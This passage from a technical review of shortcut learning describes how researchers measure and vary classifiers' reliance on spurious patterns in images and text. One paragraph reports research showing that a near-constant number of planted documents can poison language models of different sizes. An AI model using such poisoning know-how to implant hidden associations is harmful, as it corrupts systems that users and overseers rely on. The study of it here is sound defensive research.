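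Text is harder to edit cleanly. In Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, the first step is a screening test on sentence pairs that contain a suspicious pattern but have a different label from the one it usually accompanies. If the model predicts the associated label on 30% of these, against 10% where the pattern is absent, it may be using the pattern. A language model then rewrites the text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers record the change in the probability of the associated label:

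Δp = p(edited text) − p(original text)

A fall from 0.70 to 0.55 gives −0.15.

These tests can rule out patterns that correlate strongly with a label but that the model doesn't use. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10 with contradiction, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa, a related language model, met the test's criterion for relying on it. Of the ten patterns tested, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. An audit found that 94 of 100 edits preserved the correct label. Still, an edit can change other properties of a sentence, and the researchers often removed several patterns at once, so they treat Δp as an upper bound on what each pattern contributes.

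Comparing groups without editing the inputs can mislead even when the gap is consistent. *DDxBasis* (2026) tests whether a chest X-ray classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones better when an irrelevant property of the film agrees with the correct label. For film rotation, the gap in AUROC (the chance that a random positive case outranks a random negative one) was 0.046. The black corners that rotation leaves on the film didn't explain this gap. It was 0.051 after the corners were filled in, so it must have come from something else in those films.

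### Reliance or weakness

Accuracy when the pattern is absent or uninformative measures a model's skill at the core task. The change in its output when only the pattern in an input changes measures its reliance on the pattern. Together, these measurements distinguish a model that is weak at the task from one that relies on the pattern. The output changes have to be recorded for each example, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average and make an erratic model look like a weak one.

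Dembinsky and colleagues use a similar pair, testing models on images that contain only the clothing and on images that contain only the shortcut. They then subtract one accuracy from the other:

foreground preference = A_foreground − A_shortcut

Both numbers are worth keeping because models with the same foreground preference can perform very differently. A model that scores 90% and 60% has the same preference as one that scores 50% and 20%, but the first is much better at recognising clothing and gets far more from the shortcut.

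*Correlation or Causation*, which tests language models on mathematics problems with irrelevant numbers added, runs into the same issue. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports the relative drop,

(A_original − A_with irrelevant numbers) / A_original

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 81% and a fall from 20% to 18% are both relative drops of 10%. The paper therefore interprets the drop alongside both accuracies, and counts a model as strong only if its drop is small and it solves most of the problems.

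Conflicting examples can differ greatly in difficulty. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested whether models assume that one sentence follows from another when the two share most of their words. RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the conflicting pairs right on HANS, a set of sentence pairs written to expose this habit. It got 93.6% right on conflicting pairs with high word overlap from MNLI, the dataset it was trained on. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, so some of the model's errors on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar. Someone who saw only the HANS score would probably conclude that the model relied heavily on word overlap.

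The distinction also matters for fairness. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, found cases where shortcut learning wasn't responsible for a clinical model's unequal performance across patient groups.

### Patterns a model encodes but doesn't use

Another approach is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the input contained the pattern. High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but the rest of the network may not use it.

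A model can encode a misleading pattern without needing it for its task. Joshi and colleagues showed this in 2022 by adding "!!" to a quarter of MNLI examples; 90% of the examples with "!!" had the same label. A probe on the trained model detected the punctuation with 100% accuracy. When they trained on data rebalanced so that the punctuation no longer predicted the label, the probe still scored 97.7%. They then removed the punctuation information from the activations of a model trained on balanced data, and its accuracy on the task barely changed.

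They also measured *compression*, which reflects both whether a probe can extract the information and how easily it does so. Compression fell from 47.6 to 10.2 after rebalancing, while the probe's accuracy barely showed the difference because it was near its maximum. For word overlap, rebalancing lowered neither compression nor accuracy. Unlike the punctuation, shared words help determine the right answer in combination with the rest of the sentence, so tracking them is useful to a good model.

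*ICON decomposition* (2026) compares skin-cancer classifiers trained with and without a shortcut based on a microscope artefact in the images. The early layers of both encode the artefact. The classifier trained without the shortcut filters it out in later layers, while in the one trained with the shortcut, the artefact has a large influence all the way to the output.

Probe accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a model uses a piece of information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, replacing some middle-layer activations changed the predicted count even though probes could recover little about the count from them. Probes could read the count from the final-layer activations for the objects, but replacing those activations didn't affect the prediction. Probe scores also need a baseline, because even networks with random weights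 can support high probe accuracy, as *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) notes.

### Comparing attribution maps

An attribution map estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses these maps in a measure called OSCAR, which doesn't require anyone to mark where the shortcut is. OSCAR compares three models: the one being tested, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the spurious attribute.

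For each model, they divide every test image into regions, rank the regions by average attribution, and take each region's median rank across images. They then ask how far the tested model's ranking resembles the attribute model's, beyond what the balanced model would explain. If T, S and B are the rankings from the tested, attribute and balanced models, and r is the correlation between two rankings, the partial correlation is

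ρ = (r_TS − r_TB · r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²) · (1 − r_SB²))

If r_TS is 0.8, r_TB is 0.5 and r_SB is 0.4, then ρ is 0.76. If they are 0.45, 0.9 and 0.5, ρ is zero, because the resemblance to the balanced model accounts for all of the resemblance to the attribute model.

Achara and colleagues trained models to tell blond from non-blond hair in 10,000 photographs of faces, with gender as the spurious attribute. The first training set had only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women, and ρ was 0.96 with a 50-layer network and a 16-by-16 grid. When they raised the share of these conflicting examples to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, worst-group accuracy rose and ρ fell, eventually becoming negative. In chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute, ρ fell towards zero.

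Probing for gender would not have shown most of this difference in reliance, because the probe's AUROC was 0.982 on the model trained with 25 conflicting examples per group and 0.972 on the balanced model.

OSCAR depends on the quality of the maps and on images being roughly aligned, so that a region shows the same thing in each. It also compares which regions models use, and two models could use the same part of a face for different reasons. An intervention provides better evidence that the regions matter. Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of regions linked to gender and increased that of regions linked to hair colour, which raised the 50-layer network's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. Using shuffled versions of the map instead gave an average of 21.1%. On chest X-rays, the same method gained about 4 points with one network and lost about 1 with another.

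Training a model to produce good attribution maps makes the maps less trustworthy. Dembinsky and colleagues tried training methods that push attribution onto the clothing. These methods raised the agreement between the maps and the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything but the clothing masked out raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

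### Seeds and small groups

Any of these measures can vary a lot between training runs, as McCoy and colleagues found with 100 BERT runs. The starting model can matter even more than the fine-tuning run. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on the same facts about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. Each was fine-tuned to calculate angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world. Accuracy on angles between cities from both regions ranged from 7% to 50%, although the pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. Only 15 models reached 30%, so a random sample of five would include none of them about three-quarters of the time.

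In most of the models that Yang and Park fine-tuned repeatedly, the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pretraining seed. Their experiment had no planted pattern, but it shows a weakness in the common practice of fine-tuning one pretrained model several times.

When some runs succeed and others fail, it helps to report both the share that succeed and how well those runs perform, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) does. The definition of success matters too. Chou and Hoang count a run as successful if it ever gets every conflicting example right. In one setting with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs met this definition, but 15 of the 21 later went back to nearly following the shortcut.

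Conflicting test groups are often small. The usual standard error for an accuracy p on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero if the model gets 20 out of 20 right. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that these standard errors are artificially small near 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval, which the evaluation toolkit *meval* (2025) uses for accuracy, runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

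Worst-group accuracy has a further bias because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups and each group has 50 test images, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74%. Testing the model on the same images before and after editing them reduces the noise. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% when the background changes. The standard error of the difference is 5 points with two separate sets of 100 images. It is 3 points with the same 100 images if the edit makes ten correct predictions wrong and no wrong predictions correct.

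A curve can also flatten because the measure is near its limit. Accuracy on an inverted test can't fall below zero, and with ten classes, even a model that guesses starts near 10%. The spurious score is limited too. With a threshold of 0.1, an image that already has a 95% probability of being a zero can't count, however strongly the network responds to the square. Large changes in odds can also look small when probabilities are near 100%. A fall from 99.9% to 99% cuts the odds from 999:1 to 99:1, which is why some experiments measure reliance in log-odds.

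## Results of varying frequency

Most research on spurious patterns concerns ones that appear throughout the training set, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues studied patterns that appear in only a few training examples. Part of the motivation came from an earlier finding about a face classifier whose training set included a photograph of Tony Blair in front of a pink background. After training, the classifier gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background.

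### A few altered images

In their sweep, Yang and colleagues used seven patterns on the three image sets: handwritten digits, clothing, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Three patterns were small shapes of increasing strength. Three were fixed fields of random noise across the whole image, with maximum brightness of 25%, 50% or 100%. The last was the imitation of the digit one. For the digits and clothing, they altered 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100, 2,000 or 5,000 training images from the target class, and for CIFAR-10 they stopped at 1,000. They trained five networks with different seeds at each step and ran the sweep with two target classes.

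With the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered training images were enough to raise the spurious score, which counts the test images that the pattern pushes noticeably towards the target class. The increase between zero and three altered images was significant for all three datasets and both target classes. Three images are 0.005% of a 60,000-image training set. The CIFAR-10 result is especially surprising because training randomly shifted and mirrored the images, so the pattern's position varied.

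Networks generally needed more examples to learn the other patterns, and the number also depended on the network. For the strongest of the small shapes, simple fully connected networks learned the association from fewer than 100 altered images. A convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, needed slightly more. The deeper networks that Yang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 didn't learn it at all within the range they tested, but they also had different images to classify, so the difference may not be due to the architecture alone. Still, these results show that the figure of one to three examples applies to a very conspicuous pattern and doesn't hold in general.

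Fixed noise is also an artificial pattern. The natural-context experiment used NICO++ photographs, where the pattern was a context such as autumn or dim light, which looks different in every picture. Yang and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They then counted the test images from other classes in the same context that the network misclassified as the target class. Ten examples raised this count significantly in five of nine trials, and 100 were enough in every trial that used dim light or grass.

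An ordinary test set would have revealed almost none of this. Across all the networks in the main sweep, accuracy on unaltered images stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% for digits, 85.9% and 90.3% for clothing, and 87.6% and 89.3% for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on images with the pattern added fell, but it began to fall further than in the control networks only at around 10 to 100 altered training images. The spurious score, which is based on probabilities, changed with far fewer. The number of altered images needed to show an effect can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more depending on the measure.

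Yang and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect. They took networks trained with 3 to 100 altered images, removed those images from the data, and continued training for another 70 passes, as many as in the original training. The spurious scores stayed about the same. A reliance curve describes networks trained from scratch at each frequency, and lowering the frequency later doesn't bring a trained network's reliance down to the level the curve shows for the lower frequency.

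Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they report that nearly the same number of planted documents was enough to teach an association to models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more ordinary text. Anthropic, which did this work with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the result may not extend to larger models or more complex behaviours.

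### Every image carries the pattern

In these experiments the pattern never points to a wrong label. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) instead put the pattern in every training image and varied how often it agreed with the label. They added a four-pixel-wide coloured border to each CIFAR-10 training photograph, with a different colour for each of the ten classes. A fixed share of the images got the colour of their class, and the rest got one of the nine other colours at random. The test photographs had no borders.

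| Agreement rate | Conflicting images, out of 50,000 | Training accuracy from the border alone | Accuracy on photographs without borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 25,000 | 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | about 10,000 | 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | about 2,500 | 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 10.2% |

The 50% setting is a substantial correlation, since chance with ten classes is 10%. Within each class, its own colour is nine times as common as any other colour, and the border provides about 0.74 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the class. The sweep therefore has no uncorrelated control, and we don't know how much accuracy the network had already lost at 50%.

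The losses grew quickly as conflicting images became scarce. Removing the first 15,000 led to a loss of 3.4 percentage points, removing the next 7,500 to a loss of 16.3 points, and removing the last 2,500 to a loss of 48.3 points. Truong and Truong report a spread only for the 95% setting, where results from four seeds had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The first drop could therefore be partly noise, but the other two are too large to be explained that way. They trained no models between 95% and 100%, so the steepest part of the curve might begin at 96% or only when the last few conflicting images are removed.

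Accuracy without borders measures skill at the core task rather than reliance on the border, and the network saw no borderless photographs in training. The paper also lists a "shortcut reliance" of 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 for the four settings, but never defines it. These values may be accuracies on a further test set of plain grey images with coloured borders. If so, chance would be 0.1, and a network that always followed the border would score 1.0. Even then, the equal values at 80% and 95% are hard to reconcile with the 16-point fall in accuracy without borders, so I would put more weight on that accuracy.

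The scores on this curve depend heavily on the network and how it is trained. The sweep used a small convolutional network. At the 95% setting, an 18-layer network with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using each batch's statistics, scored 78.1%, about the same as the small network at 50%. Part of that advantage must come from the larger network being better at recognising objects. Changing only the strength of weight decay moved the small network's score between 26% and 69%.

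Truong and Truong explain their results through weight decay. They argue that solutions that use the shortcut need larger weights, so weight decay slowly pushes the network away from them, and that this takes longer when the correlation is stronger. Their results only partly fit this explanation. The 18-layer network was most accurate with a medium amount of weight decay, out of the three amounts they tried. But the small network reached its best accuracy, 69%, with very weak weight decay, and only 55% to 58% in the medium range, which should have favoured real features.

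### Agreement rates in medical images

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, varied the agreement rate on three image sets with two labels each. They call what they varied conditional prevalence, which is the share of images with one version of the pattern that have the matching label. This is the same as the agreement rate because both labels and both versions of the pattern are about equally common in their training data.

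The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of ordinarily trained networks at an agreement rate of 95%. Pattern and label are uncorrelated in the balanced test, and their agreement rate is 5% in the inverted test.

| Image set | Task | Pattern | Standard test | Balanced test | Inverted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morpho-MNIST | Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes | 96 | 95 | 88 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs, in X-rays | Patient's sex | 79 | 79 | 46 |
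| OCT | Drusen (deposits under the retina), in eye scans | Artificial image filter | 99 | 92 | 74 |

On the inverted chest X-rays, the network ranked patients slightly worse than chance, although the standard test showed no sex-related problem. The eye-scan result is less certain than it looks, because results from the five networks trained on different portions of the data had a standard deviation of 15 points.

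For the sweep, Müller and Berens compared ordinary training with several corrections and plotted how much each correction improved results on the inverted test. Rebalancing repeats the rare combinations of label and pattern until all combinations are equally common. The other corrections train the network to keep information about the pattern out of the part of its internal representation that predicts the label.

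On Morpho-MNIST, no correction helped much until the agreement rate passed 85%. At 95%, most added about 5 to 10 points, and at 98% the best added 25 to 30. On the eye scans, gains appeared at about 90% to 93% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the chest X-rays, several corrections already helped at 70% to 85%.

These gains measure reliance only indirectly, because a small gain may mean either that the ordinary network barely used the pattern or that the correction failed. For Morpho-MNIST the first explanation is more likely, because the same corrections worked well at higher agreement rates. Large gains are easier to interpret because AUROC can't exceed 100. A gain of at least 25 points means that the ordinary network scored no more than 75 at an agreement rate of 98%, compared with 88 at 95%. By the same reasoning, the ordinary network on the eye scans fell from 74 to 60 or lower.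 In both cases, raising the agreement rate by three percentage points lowered AUROC by at least 13 points.

The chest X-rays probably behave differently because the task is hard. Müller and Berens tested how well a simple nearest-neighbour classifier could read each label from the ordinary network's internal representation. It detected fluid with 68% accuracy and sex with 89%. For the digits, the figures were 87% for the task and 100% for stroke thickness, and for the eye scans they were 84% and 95%. Sex was the hardest of the three patterns to detect, but it had the largest lead over its task. This comparison is only suggestive, because the networks had already trained on correlated data, and a network that relies on sex may learn less about fluid. They were also trained to predict the pattern as a second task, so they may represent it better than an ordinary classifier would.

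### Why the curves have different shapes

Reliance on a rare pattern rises steeply at the very start of the scale and then levels off. When every image carries the pattern, reliance changes mostly at the very end of the scale. This difference depends mainly on whether any training examples contradict the pattern.

Yang and colleagues analysed the rare case with linear regression on two equally common classes, where some examples of one class carry the pattern. For a rare pattern and no weight decay, solving their equations gives approximately

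change in output ≈ c · pS / (N + pS)

Here p is the prevalence, S is the squared size of the pattern, and N is the variance of the noise in the same input direction. The constant c lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the core feature becomes clearer. When p is close to zero, the change grows in proportion to p. Once pS is much larger than N, more examples make almost no difference.

The formula reaches half its maximum when p equals N/S. If the squared pattern size is 10,000 times the noise variance, this happens at 0.01% of the data, or 6 images out of 60,000. At only 100 times the noise variance, reaching half the maximum takes 600 images. Yang and colleagues describe the steep rise as a phase transition at zero, but the formula is smooth and looks like a jump only when the horizontal axis runs up to several percent. The formula also suggests that adding random noise to the inputs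 should reduce reliance on the pattern by raising N. In their real networks, both added noise and weight decay reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it.

A regression like this depends only on the share of examples with the pattern, whereas the language-model results depended on the number of such examples, not their share. A likely reason is that networks learn through small updates. Each example with the pattern strengthens the association, and examples without it do little to weaken it, so adding ordinary data barely reduces the effect. This would also explain why further training on clean images left the spurious scores unchanged.

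Examples without the pattern can still matter when nearly a whole class carries it, because then its absence becomes informative. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the researchers put a red square on training images of sheep but not on images of cows. The test images had no squares, and the network often labelled sheep as cows. Accuracy on sheep fell as more of the sheep in the training data carried the square. Suppose there are equally many sheep and cows, and a share q of the sheep have the square. The chance that an image without a square shows a cow is

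1 / (2 − q)

If half the images show sheep and only sheep images have the square, the chance that an image without the square is not a sheep is 53% when a tenth of the sheep images have it, 91% when nine-tenths do, and 100% when they all do. In Yang and colleagues' largest setting for clothing, about 1,000 of the 6,000 images in the target class still had no pattern. This and the clear differences between the kinds of clothing probably helped keep accuracy on unaltered images steady.

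When every example carries the pattern, the conflicting examples raise the loss of a model that relies on it. If there are two equally common labels and the pattern is the only input, the model minimises its average loss by giving the label the pattern suggests a probability equal to the agreement rate, a. The remaining loss is H(a), the uncertainty formula used earlier to compare prevalence and agreement rate.

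| Agreement rate | Loss that remains, in bits per example |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 99.99% | 0.0015 |
| 100% | 0 |

Learning the core feature can reduce a model's loss only by the amount that remains. At an 80% agreement rate, the possible reduction is large, and most networks will learn the core feature if they can. At 99%, it is small, and whether a network learns the core feature depends more on how hard that feature is. This fits the medical results, where performance on the easy digit task dropped only at very high agreement rates, while performance on the harder chest X-ray task dropped at lower ones. A higher agreement rate may also make the pattern easier to learn. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that networks learned a shortcut more readily when it correlated more strongly with the true label.

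The choice of axis also accounts for part of the apparent cliff. Going from 95% to 98% removes three-fifths of the conflicting examples, the same fraction as going from 50% to 80%, although the first step looks much smaller. If we plot reliance against the logarithm of the conflicting share, the two steps have the same width and much of the sudden fall spreads out. We can't plot 100% on that axis, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

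### Why 100% is a different problem from 99%

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, of which 100 conflict with the pattern. A model that relies only on the pattern and is 99% confident loses 6.6 bits on each conflicting example and 0.0145 bits on each aligned one. The conflicting examples make up 1% of the data but account for 82% of the total loss. If the model becomes any more confident in the pattern, its loss on the conflicting examples rises by more than its loss on the aligned ones falls. To reduce its total loss further, it has to learn something else that predicts the label.

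When no training examples conflict with the misleading pattern, more confidence in the pattern always lowers the loss. A network can therefore bring its training loss close to zero without learning anything about the objects. Truong and Truong's network seems to have learned almost nothing about them, since its accuracy was 10.2% with ten classes, which is close to chance. A classifier based on the objects would have fit the training labels equally well.

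At 99%, the core feature predicts the labels better than the spurious one, but the network can also fit the labels by relying on the spurious feature and memorising the exceptions, as the original Waterbirds network did. A few counterexamples therefore make it possible to learn the core feature but don't guarantee it.

The difference also affects which remedies are available. Balancing the data by repeating conflicting examples means counting each one 19 times as much as an aligned example at an agreement rate of 95%, 49 times at 98% and 99 times at 99%. Müller and Berens did this on the chest X-rays at 95% and raised the AUROC on the inverted test from 46 to 84. At 100% there are no conflicting examples to repeat, and no weighting of the aligned examples can separate the pattern from the core feature. Separating them requires other data, such as the birds on random backgrounds that Zaazou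 and Thomas used.

A small dataset can have no conflicting examples by chance. If an experimenter gives each of 100 examples a 1% chance of conflicting, the set has none 37% of the time. The same happens with 1,000 examples and a 0.1% chance. Some runs labeled 99% or 99.9% would then be runs at 100%, and averaging them with the others would blur the most important part of the curve. Fixing the exact number of conflicting examples avoids this.

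LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze mathematically what happens when the spurious pattern matches the label in nearly 100% of training examples. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. The third number is the spurious pattern, and it equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label alone, so a network has to learn to combine them, whereas it can use the third number directly.

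They prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the third number first, and that its influence grows exponentially. The network soon classifies the aligned examples with high confidence. Those examples then contribute little to further updates, and the network barely learns the first two numbers.

Their main theorem covers the case where λ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d as the lists get longer. Accuracy then approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones. This happens with roughly as much training data as the network would need to learn the correct rule if the third number were uninformative. The amount of data grows with d much faster than λ has to shrink, so training may include ever more conflicting examples while the network still gets nearly all of them wrong. For a rare pattern without counterexamples, the number of examples seemed to matter more than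 their share. But in this model, even many counterexamples don't help if the aligned examples outnumber them by enough, at least within the training length the theorem covers.

When λ stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule too. It doesn't forget the third number, and separate groups of neurons end up representing the two features. The early phase, in which the third number takes over, is the same in both cases, so networks trained at 99% and 100% may look alike for much of training. Stopping a sweep too early could hide the difference.

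## Varying the strength of the pattern relative to the real signal

Two patterns can appear equally often, predict the label equally well and still affect a network very differently. Yang and colleagues' networks learned the brightest noise pattern from one to three images but needed many more for the small shapes. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) kept frequency fixed in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by training networks on pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested new combinations, such as the colour of one class with the shape of another. Three kinds of network nearly always gave the label that matched the colour. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

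Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks favour cues with short descriptions, and that colour has a shorter description than shape. This may explain why there is a ranking, but to draw a reliance curve, an experimenter needs a way to move a pattern up or down it.

### Six ways to strengthen a pattern

A token, in the table below, is a word or part of a word.

| Change | Example | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
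| Higher amplitude | Brighten a noise pattern | May obscure the object |
| Larger image area | Enlarge a coloured square | Leaves less room for the object |
| More inserted tokens | Put 20 dates in a film review instead of one | Lengthens the text |
| Repetition through a text | Write every sentence in Spanish instead of one | Makes the pattern visible in any short excerpt |
| Less noise | Use exactly the same shade of blue every time | Makes the training examples less varied |
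| Simpler form | Replace a rule that combines four inputs with one that combines two | Changes what the network has to compute |

Researchers often treat different ways of strengthening a pattern as making it "easier". Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, point out that definitions of the term differ drastically. Some papers count the straight segments needed to separate the classes, and others measure how much noise a feature has. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that it remains unclear exactly what makes a feature easy to learn in natural images.

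A spurious pattern can have a large amplitude and still be hard to learn. Qiu and colleagues used inputs made of +1s and −1s, with a core rule and a spurious rule that each multiplied a fixed set of these numbers together. If the set has only one number, making that number ten times larger lets a network use it with a much smaller weight. If the set has four, no single number predicts the product, so a network that treats them separately learns nothing from them, however large they are. When the spurious rule multiplied fewer numbers, networks took longer to learn the core rule. Even a spurious rule nearly as complex as the core rule slowed them down.

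In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish two ways to change a feature's availability, or how easily a model can extract it. Amplification scales the feature up or repeats it, while nesting passes it through layers of nonlinear transformation. They also describe two earlier studies that changed how much of a feature an image contains.

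In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) drew ten features (three shapes, three textures and four colours) and made each class a pair of them, such as a blue circle with a triangle. After training, they showed the network pairs of features taken from different classes and counted how often it gave each feature's label. Preference for a feature rose roughly in line with the number of pixels it covered. When they swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the preferences swapped too. With size controlled, the network showed no general preference for colour, shape or texture.

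Wolff and Wolff also made the blue circle noisier by varying its hue, which lowered the network's preference for it. Shifting its colour towards that of the green circle lowered the preference for both circles. Leaving a feature out of some of its class's images also lowered the preference for that feature, though in this report's terms that changes prevalence rather than strength. They summarise the results as signal minus noise, with pixel count as the signal. The formula is useful for identifying what to control, but its terms have no common unit, so we can't use it to calculate how many extra pixels would make up for a given variation in hue.

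### Strength in training and strength at test time

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, used test images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The texture originally filled the background too. They covered the background with white at six levels of opacity and tested whether a network's internal representation of an image was closer to its representation of an image with the same shape or of one with the same texture.

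With the textured background fully visible, a standard 50-layer network matched images by shape only 2% of the time. With a white background, it did so slightly more than half the time, and several other networks reached 70% to 80%. The networks had finished training before the experiment began, so the curve shows how they respond to different amounts of texture, not what they would have learned from training images with less texture.

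Wolff and Wolff found the same with a similar network and a different test. The network classified 21% of the original images by shape (excluding those it matched to neither cue), 66% after they masked the background, and 88% after they also halved the size of the object. The network never changed, so its measured "texture bias" depends partly on the test images.

Any experiment that varies the pattern's strength can confuse the effect of strength during training with its effect at test time. Suppose an experimenter trains one network with a faint square and another with a bright one, then tests each with the square it was trained on. If the network trained on the faint square responds less, it may have learned a weaker association, or the faint square may just be harder to see in the test images. Testing both networks with both squares separates the two explanations.

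### More tokens are not just a larger dose

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into the training texts of one class. They trained language models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. A single inserted token could be enough to sway a model's predictions. After training with one date per text, a model assigned 24,686 of 25,000 test texts containing a date to the class that had contained dates in training, compared with 14,003 for the base model.

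They then compared accuracy on texts with and without the tokens. The gap grew with the rank of the add-on when there was one token per text, but usually shrank with rank when tokens made up 10% of the text. In the 10% case, the gap for the smallest model on film reviews fell from 20.1 percentage points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64. This reversal suggests that extra tokens do more than enlarge the same effect.

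Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a higher rank makes models more robust to heavy token insertion. But in this comparison the tokens appear only in texts of the class they point to, so they help the model answer correctly. The gap between accuracy with and without the tokens therefore can't be larger than the model's error rate without them. A higher-rank add-on that learned the task better would narrow this gap even if it relied on the tokens just as much. A test with the tokens in the wrong class would show whether a higher rank reduces reliance on the tokens or only helps the model learn the task.

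### Weakening the core feature

Dimming the bird or brightening the background makes the background stronger relative to the bird, so either change can push a model towards the background. The two changes aren't equivalent, because dimming the bird also makes the task harder.

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, define strength by noise, which makes the difference easy to calculate. In their model, the label equals a signal from the core feature plus some random noise, the core noise. The spurious pattern equals the label plus noise of its own, the spurious noise. If V_core and V_spurious are the variances of the two, the predictor with the lowest training error gives the core feature a share of the weight equal to

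α = V_spurious / (V_core + V_spurious)

The rest goes to the spurious pattern. At test time the pattern no longer carries information about the label, and the lowest achievable error, measured as half the average squared error, is V_core / 2.

| | V_core | V_spurious | Weight on core feature, α | Lowest achievable test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Noisier core feature | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
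| Cleaner spurious pattern | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both changes move the same amount of weight to the pattern. But making the core feature noisier also quadruples the error even a perfect model would make. An experimenter who looked only at the test error would overestimate how much the model had come to rely on the pattern.

Ye and colleagues tested the idea on Dominoes, a set of images that each show a photograph of an object above a handwritten digit. They varied core noise, the share of photographs that don't match the training label, and spurious noise, the share of digits that don't match it. They set each to 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, giving 25 combinations. Spurious noise is one minus the agreement rate, so it measures frequency as much as strength. The varying hue of Wolff and Wolff's circle was a different kind of noise, because the circle always appeared with the right label.

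After training each network, they retrained only its last layer on data in which the digit no longer predicted the label. This measures how well the earlier layers kept the core feature, rather than how much the original network relied on the digit. For comparison, they also retrained the last layer of the network as it was before it saw any Dominoes images. Training on Dominoes helped by up to 6.7 percentage points when the photographs were less noisy than the digits. As the photographs became noisier or the digits cleaner, the gain shrank and became a loss of up to 12 points.

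On Waterbirds, they raised core noise from 0% to 10% by flipping the labels of equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images, which kept spurious noise at 5%. Training went from improving worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points to reducing it by 5.5, and was already harmful at 6% core noise. There are only 240 conflicting images, and flipping the label of one makes it match the background. By my calculation, about 144 of the 240 have the background's label instead of the bird's at 6% core noise, and all of them do at 10%. Weakening the core feature this way therefore also removes the counterexamples, which may be why training turned harmful just above 5%.

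Their remedy, also called Freeze then Train, extracts some features from the pretrained network without using the labels, freezes them, and trains the rest as usual. On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, its worst-group accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. Blurring the birds would weaken the core feature without changing the labels, and Bell and colleagues did something similar by adding noise to the birds.

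### Rating features against each other

In 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked whether each feature of a text has a strength that predicts which of two features a model will learn. They used 37 features, each with two values. Some were properties of the whole text, such as whether it was in Spanish or English, code or prose, or formal or casual. Others were behaviours, such as lying or giving harmful advice, or planted marks, such as a random string or a particular emoji.

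To compare two features, they trained a classifier on two cells of a grid and tested it on the other two.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | Training, label X | Test |
| **English** | Test | Training, label Y |

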